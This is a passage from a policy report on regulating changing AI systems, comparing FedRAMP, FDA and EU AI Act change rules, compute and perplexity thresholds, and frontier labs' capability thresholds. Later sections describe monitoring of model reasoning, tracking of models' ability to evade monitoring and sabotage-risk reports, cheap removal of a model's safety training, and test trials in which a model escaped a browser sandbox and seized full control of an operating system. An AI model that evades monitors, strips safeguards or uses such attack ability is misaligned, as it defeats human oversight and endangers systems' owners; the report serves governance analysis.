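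Continuous data would still be useful as an alarm. If the agent normally grants refunds on 4% of complaints and the rate jumps to 9% the day after a model update, the firm should investigate that morning instead of waiting for its January review. The firm can't tell from the jump whether the new model is too generous or the old one was too strict, so someone has to read the cases and decide whether the updated agent may keep running.

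## Deciding when a changed system needs fresh approval

An approval covers the version of a product that somebody examined, but AI products change often. Within a month, a vendor may replace an agent's model, rewrite its standing instructions and connect it to more databases. The agent may add thousands of notes to its memory, and a customer may widen its permissions. After any of these changes, the original test results may no longer apply to the agent in use.

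Requiring fresh approval for every change delays security fixes, as happened with the government's encryption certificates, but never requiring it lets an approval stand even when the system is no longer the one that was reviewed. FedRAMP, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU AI Act all require fresh approval for some changes and not others, but they differ on which changes need it.

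### FedRAMP: notice instead of permission

Cloud companies used to need permission for most significant changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which describes the old process, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system." The company analyzed the effect on security, and agency officials reviewed the analysis. In April 2025 FedRAMP described "devastating bottlenecks" in these requests. It proposed letting authorized companies make most changes without asking first.

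The current rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with grace periods for companies that already hold a certification.

| Kind of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and code fixes | Nothing beyond its own records |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
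| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
| Certification class change | Moving from Class B to Class C | Obtain a new assessment |

The notices must give the reason for the change, its effect on customers, the plan for testing it and the name of whoever approved it. The company doesn't need agencies' consent, but the notice period of thirty business days gives an agency that dislikes the planned change about six weeks to object or prepare to leave. FedRAMP can still demand advance approval from a company under a corrective action plan.

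Companies no longer have to delay security fixes. They can install ordinary patches without notifying anyone, and in an emergency they can make even a transformative change before submitting the paperwork.

Most of the scheduling company's 250 releases a year would be routine. Its move to a new login system would probably be adaptive, so agencies would hear about it within two weeks instead of at the next yearly assessment. FedRAMP also expects companies to check that existing functions still work after an adaptive change. That check might have revealed that the nightly script had stopped disabling unused accounts.

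However, the company itself decides whether a change is "transformative," which requires telling customers six weeks beforehand, or "adaptive," which allows telling them two weeks afterward. FedRAMP's main safeguard is that the company must record how it classified each change and produce the record on request.

### The FDA: approval for changes not yet made

The FDA's review of medical devices has a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness.

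Since 2023 the FDA has authorized some devices together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the manufacturer expects to make later. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
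- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test it against preset pass marks and release the update.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing addresses those risks.

The FDA reviews every listed change along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. If the manufacturer releases a retrained model that misses a pass mark, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could seek to seize it.

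The FDA authorized Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

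This kind of plan suits a product whose makers know roughly how it will improve. It does not allow them to change the device's purpose, replace its model at will or let it keep learning on its own, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

Few manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts another 22 in radiology in 2025. Those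 two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the three counts cannot all be right. One reason may be that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, as the radiology review found.

Even by the highest figure, five in six devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate at the time of application, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate them. Existing plans are also hard for outsiders to judge. None of the public summaries in the radiology review described continuous performance monitoring or gave the threshold at which a decline would trigger retraining.

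### The AI Act: a new assessment after a substantial modification

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats a system modified in this way as new, so it needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, however, providers can reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

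Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. Because most providers assess their own systems, outsiders may never question a vague description. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider.

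CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also feeds the system performance reviews to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or if its HR department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Lowering the cut-off changes no code but can change who gets an interview.

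Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described these guidelines as forthcoming. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's high-risk duties start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, eight months later than for standalone systems.

### One agent gains a payment tool

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that reads patients' messages, rates how urgent each one is and books appointments. US veterans' hospitals use it as a FedRAMP-certified cloud service, the FDA has authorized the urgency rating as a medical device, and hospitals in the EU use it as a high-risk system. The company now connects the agent to a payment system so that it can reimburse patients' travel costs, up to $200 each. The model is the same, and a test of its urgency ratings would give the same results. But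 the agent can now pay the wrong person, and patients have a reason to trick it.

**FedRAMP.** The change is probably transformative, because FedRAMP's own example of a transformative AI change includes integrating a new third-party service, and here patients' bank details would go to a payment provider. The veterans' hospitals would then get six weeks' warning. If the payment service was already part of the company's certified product, the company could argue that the change was only adaptive, and the hospitals might learn of it two weeks after the first payments. Because FedRAMP's rules are about the security of the service, the notice might not cover whether the agent reimburses the right people.

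The FDA might never hear about the payment tool. The company would judge for itself whether the tool changed the device's intended use or safety. It could reasonably conclude that neither had changed, because reimbursing a bus fare is not medical care and the urgency rating works as before. A tool that ordered medicines would change the device's intended use, which a change plan could not authorize.

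**The AI Act.** The agent's original purpose is still to rate urgency, but the change may have affected its compliance with the high-risk requirements. A nurse can move an appointment after disagreeing with a booking but cannot recover money by overruling a payment. The system also has a new weakness that attackers could exploit. According to CERRE, adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously could affect compliance. The company would therefore probably need a new assessment, unless it had planned for the payment tool in the original one.

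The three sets of rules also rank other changes differently:

| Change | FedRAMP | FDA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool, same model | Six weeks' notice | Probably nothing | Probably a new assessment |
| Stronger model, same tools | Notice afterwards | New application, unless a plan covers it | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| Tool that orders medicines | Six weeks' notice | New application | Probably a new assessment |

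FedRAMP treats a new connection as more serious than a new model, which suits AI agents fairly well. The FDA is most likely to examine changes to the model, because its rules developed around devices whose main risk is a wrong reading.

The outcome also depends on who makes the connection. FedRAMP's notification rules apply to changes that companies make to their own services, so they may not apply if a hospital, rather than the vendor, connects the payment system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to inform the original vendor, so the vendor might keep updating the agent without knowing that it can move money.

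None of this helps with the kitchen-equipment firm's refund agent. No federal agency uses it, it is not a medical device, and it is probably not high-risk. Nobody had to assess it before it went into service, so there is no approved version to compare it with. CERRE describes the same problem with general-purpose systems that gain agentic features after release.

### Counting tools and permissions as changes

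CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines list the layers at which a system can change, including the model; the tools, data sources and prompts around it; safeguards such as output filters; and the arrangements for human oversight. A provider that checked every layer could not dismiss the payment tool just because the model was the same. The proposal fits the view of Nannini and colleagues that the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model is the agent's ability to call on external tools.

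The FDA may be moving in the same direction. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper considers both how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the approach. Under this approach, a device that began ordering tests would count as riskier even if its model stayed the same.

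The main objection is that reviewers could not keep up. Suppose an agency uses 40 cloud services and each changes a tool, prompt or permission once a week. If every change required a notice, the agency would receive 2,080 a year, or eight every working day. People who receive that many notices soon stop reading them carefully. CERRE adds that companies may avoid improving their systems if each improvement could trigger a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to CERRE's series, and companies like them would bear much of the cost of those assessments. But FedRAMP's bottlenecks are independent evidence that reviewers struggle to keep up.

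The objection is much weaker against a rule that counts only expansions of what a system can do. Such a rule could require a company to give notice when its agent gains the ability to move money, delete records or contact outsiders, but not when the company fixes a bug or removes a permission. Software can compare an agent's permissions before and after an update, so sorting most changes would take little staff time. The comparison would miss a new prompt that made the agent pay out more freely through a tool it already had, so the company would still need to monitor payments.

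Small expansions can also add up. If the hospital agent's $200 limit rose by 10% a month, it would exceed $620 after a year, even though no single increase looked important. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden.

Such a review needs a fixed point of comparison. A manufacturer can seek FDA clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version authorized before any changes under that plan. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in software that governs updates to medical AI. The researchers repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis and compared each version with the original, whose sensitivity was 0.723.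 One version scored 0.702, above the minimum of 0.66, but the software referred it for clinical review because the drop exceeded the permitted 0.015. The researchers had introduced that fault deliberately and chose the thresholds for illustration, so the trial shows that the mechanism works but not how many real problems it would find.

A fixed baseline for each product still would not catch problems that arise when products interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it sounds an alarm afterwards. The first vendor improves its score for elderly patients, following a change plan it declared in advance. The alarm system, which its own vendor validated on the old scores, may now miss patients who are deteriorating, even though nobody has changed it. The hospital could retest the alarms after each update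 to the score, but only if it knew about the update, and the AI Act contains little on how companies and their customers should notify one another.

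## Training compute and other single-number triggers

FedRAMP, the FDA and the AI Act all rely on someone to judge whether a change is big enough to matter. Lawmakers writing rules for the most capable AI models have often tried to avoid this judgment by using a compute threshold. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the amount of compute is harder to dispute than whether the model is dangerous.

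### Estimating the number

The usual approximation for a language model is

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N.

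The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens is over it:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is under it:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The developer of the smaller model would cross the threshold if it continued training to about 24 trillion tokens, and it would know this when planning the run. Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Tests of a model's abilities can't give such early notice, because there is no model to test when the run is being planned.

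A regulator with access to the developer's records can check the training compute figure against the hardware used. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them running for 30 days perform about 10^25 operations.

A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because N counts only the parameters used for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's threshold.

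### Where legislators drew the line

| Rule | Compute threshold | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans and safety test results to the government |
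| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk." A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can apply the same designation to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

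The revenue tests exempt small companies and universities from the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build, since a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything.

### More models cross the line each year

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in December 2023, outside estimates put only a few models, such as GPT-4, above it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In spring 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

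More companies can also afford training runs of this size. The 30-day run described above uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, not counting staff, data and failed attempts.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in October that a federal bill Anthropic had drafted, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in November he put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that compliance costs would favor the richest laboratories.

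A rule could set its compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a company's duties would depend on what its rivals had trained. The rule would also stop covering models that had not become any safer. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone break into a hospital's network, it can still do so after a competitor trains one with 10^28.

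### Strong models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), cites his explanation that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute. McCandlish added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

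The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26, so Sacks's figure of 10^27 may be right for some models. But a threshold of 10^25 would not be a hundred times below the compute used for many of Anthropic's best models, contrary to what his comparison suggests.

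The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. Developers usually keep the figure secret, and McCandlish thinks outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models but has since lowered that estimate. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute too, the forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold are too high.

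Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The 200-billion-parameter model above used 1.9 times as much compute as the smaller one. A developer who waited seven or eight months could match the larger model's performance with the smaller model's compute and stay below the EU's threshold.

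Distillation can lower the total further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on 2 trillion tokens would use about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold.

SB 53's measure of training compute includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. But the same amount of compute can improve a model's useful abilities much more at this stage than in further training to predict text, so two models with similar totals may differ greatly in what they can do.

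Developers can also let a finished model work for longer on each problem. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote a million tokens of reasoning before answering, it would use 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about one 45-millionth of its training compute. None of that would count toward the threshold, even if the extra reasoning let the model solve a problem it had previously failed.

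Tools that turn a model into an agent add nothing to N or D. The kitchen-equipment firm's writing tool gained access to the outbox and the payment system without any new training. Removing a model's safeguards can also take little compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of compute.

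Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling." A model trained with a lot of compute would get closer scrutiny, but one trained with less would not be exempt if tests or its degree of autonomy suggested more danger. This is the most defensible use of a compute threshold, and it resembles the EU's approach, which presumes that models above a threshold need closer oversight and lets regulators designate others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more likely to miss dangerous models, because they don't count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model.

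### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use it to compare their models. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss.

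OpenAI published its own scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing among 2.7 equally likely options and the mathematics model among 2.1. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70.

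On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, based a policy proposal on this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't give a value for this limit or explain who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, though a shared measure would have to come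 before any agreed value.

Perplexity has one advantage over compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the calculations, the model's training compute falls below the old threshold but its perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a comment making this point from a METR staff member speaking personally. The post welcomes the data but doubts that the measure is enough.

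The post explains that scores are hard to compare between companies because they tokenize text differently and train on different data. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the test text and adjusting for tokenization. Deciding where to set the limit would be harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the post also quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would be useful only if somebody knew roughly what a model at 0.70 could do.

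### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. According to the blog post, OpenAI's own data show that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Within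 that period, METR's time horizon grew about 39-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At equal perplexity, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open models overall rose by 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, with a range from about a third to three-quarters of the current rate. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to those companies, especially once a cap gave them a reason to put more effort into the stages it didn't restrict.

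Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z could otherwise be brilliant, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A regulator would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. A compute threshold is harder to game in this respect, because a company has to train the model with fewer calculations to stay under it.

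Kaplan is still concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A compute limit that counted reinforcement learning would leave less room for this shift, so the two limits might work better together than either alone.

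Anthropic has an interest in this argument, as OpenAI does in its own, since each company would prefer a limit that slows its rivals more. But the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses two OpenAI models. Kaplan also does not reject loss altogether, but would track it alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would have to measure overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring on a trained model, so these measures would not provide the early notice that made training compute attractive to legislators.

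## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

A capability threshold depends on what a trained model can do. It doesn't provide the early notice that a compute threshold does, but it can identify a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute. Some capability thresholds are simple to check. The kitchen firm could test whether a new tool can move money by asking it for a refund in a copy of the payment system. But an AI company can't test whether its model could shut down a power grid by letting it try. The company has to work out which capability would make that harm possible, then find safe ways to test for it.

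### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), starts by defining severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas where AI might cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, one fear is that a single person with a capable enough model could break into military or industrial systems.

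OpenAI then defines the capability that would make the harm possible, at two levels. These are the levels for cybersecurity:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use |
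| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the easy ways in. OpenAI's April 2025 definition contains no numbers, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened." The lack of detail has also helped the wording last. OpenAI still used the definition in September 2026, after retiring the tests it once used for High.

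The tests use proxies for the real danger. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Biology tests use less direct proxies. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how mutations change the behavior of SHP2, a well-studied human protein that is not itself a threat.

Safeguards take time to build, so a company also wants a warning level below the threshold. OpenAI's High level serves partly as a warning for Critical, and the company also sets "indicative thresholds" on individual tests. For SHP2, the indicative threshold is an average R² of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting one is difficult. Anthropic's first policy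 relied on a "6x scaling buffer," meant to give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold scale-up away. But in an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment. Anthropic also set a fixed interval for testing, which was initially three months. It missed one deadline by three days and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

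After seeing the results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards for the model. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards in the last column of the table then apply. The framework describes the safeguards for High in advance. For Critical, it contained only an instruction to halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards.

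### Astra reaches the Critical level

Models moved through these levels quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, still in development, was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold.

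The automated tests showed a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The last two tests in the table come from Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in to test Astra.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 1 | 10 |
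| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks from start to finish (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI's security experts also ran longer trials on real products. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, and told it to break in. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts' copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

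The evidence was strong but mixed in places. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" systems. A company determined to keep its model at High could have used these results to make a credible case.

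During Astra's development, OpenAI restricted the model's network access, encrypted its stored weights and paused any work on it that did not yet meet the new controls. The August 7 decision also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software checks the model's reasoning and actions and pages staff about likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work it checks.

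It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework called for. OpenAI defined the new controls over the following weeks and stopped only the Astra work that fell short of them. A separate pause in training that month followed a security incident. Stopping only part of the Astra work fits the framework's wording if the controls amounted to a Critical standard, but OpenAI made that judgment itself and has kept its full safeguards report internal.

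Astra went on general release on September 3, 27 days after it was first announced. It refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also monitors most outside use of the model with tools, and reserves its more advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. Ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The restriction also hinders some defenders, who use such exploits to find out which flaws are urgent. OpenAI acknowledged that it would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

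### Claude, Gemini and AI research

Thresholds for AI research are harder to test than thresholds for break-ins, which either work or don't, because they require comparing a model with an employee. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was roughly the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

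In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Anthropic had already promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks after publishing the report.

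The subjectivity comes from having to judge what a test score implies about a broader capability, as OpenAI's results show. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the company's tests contains 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours to days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them (78%), a score OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for High. But no particular number of fixed bugs makes a model equivalent to an engineer, who also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

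Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the Gemini 4 Argon model against them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The report's "holistic assessment" of AI research also finds that the model does not significantly accelerate such research from end to end. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Google's safeguards for the model include monitoring accounts after launch and a trusted-access program called Fairwind.

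### From a weak network to a hardened one in eight months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' cyber ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

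Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also broke into an industrial control system that no earlier model had breached, in 3 of 10 attempts. These early ranges were easy in some respects because, as AISI noted, they had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

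AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in. The model started on a machine with access to the network but no login, and was told only to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section.

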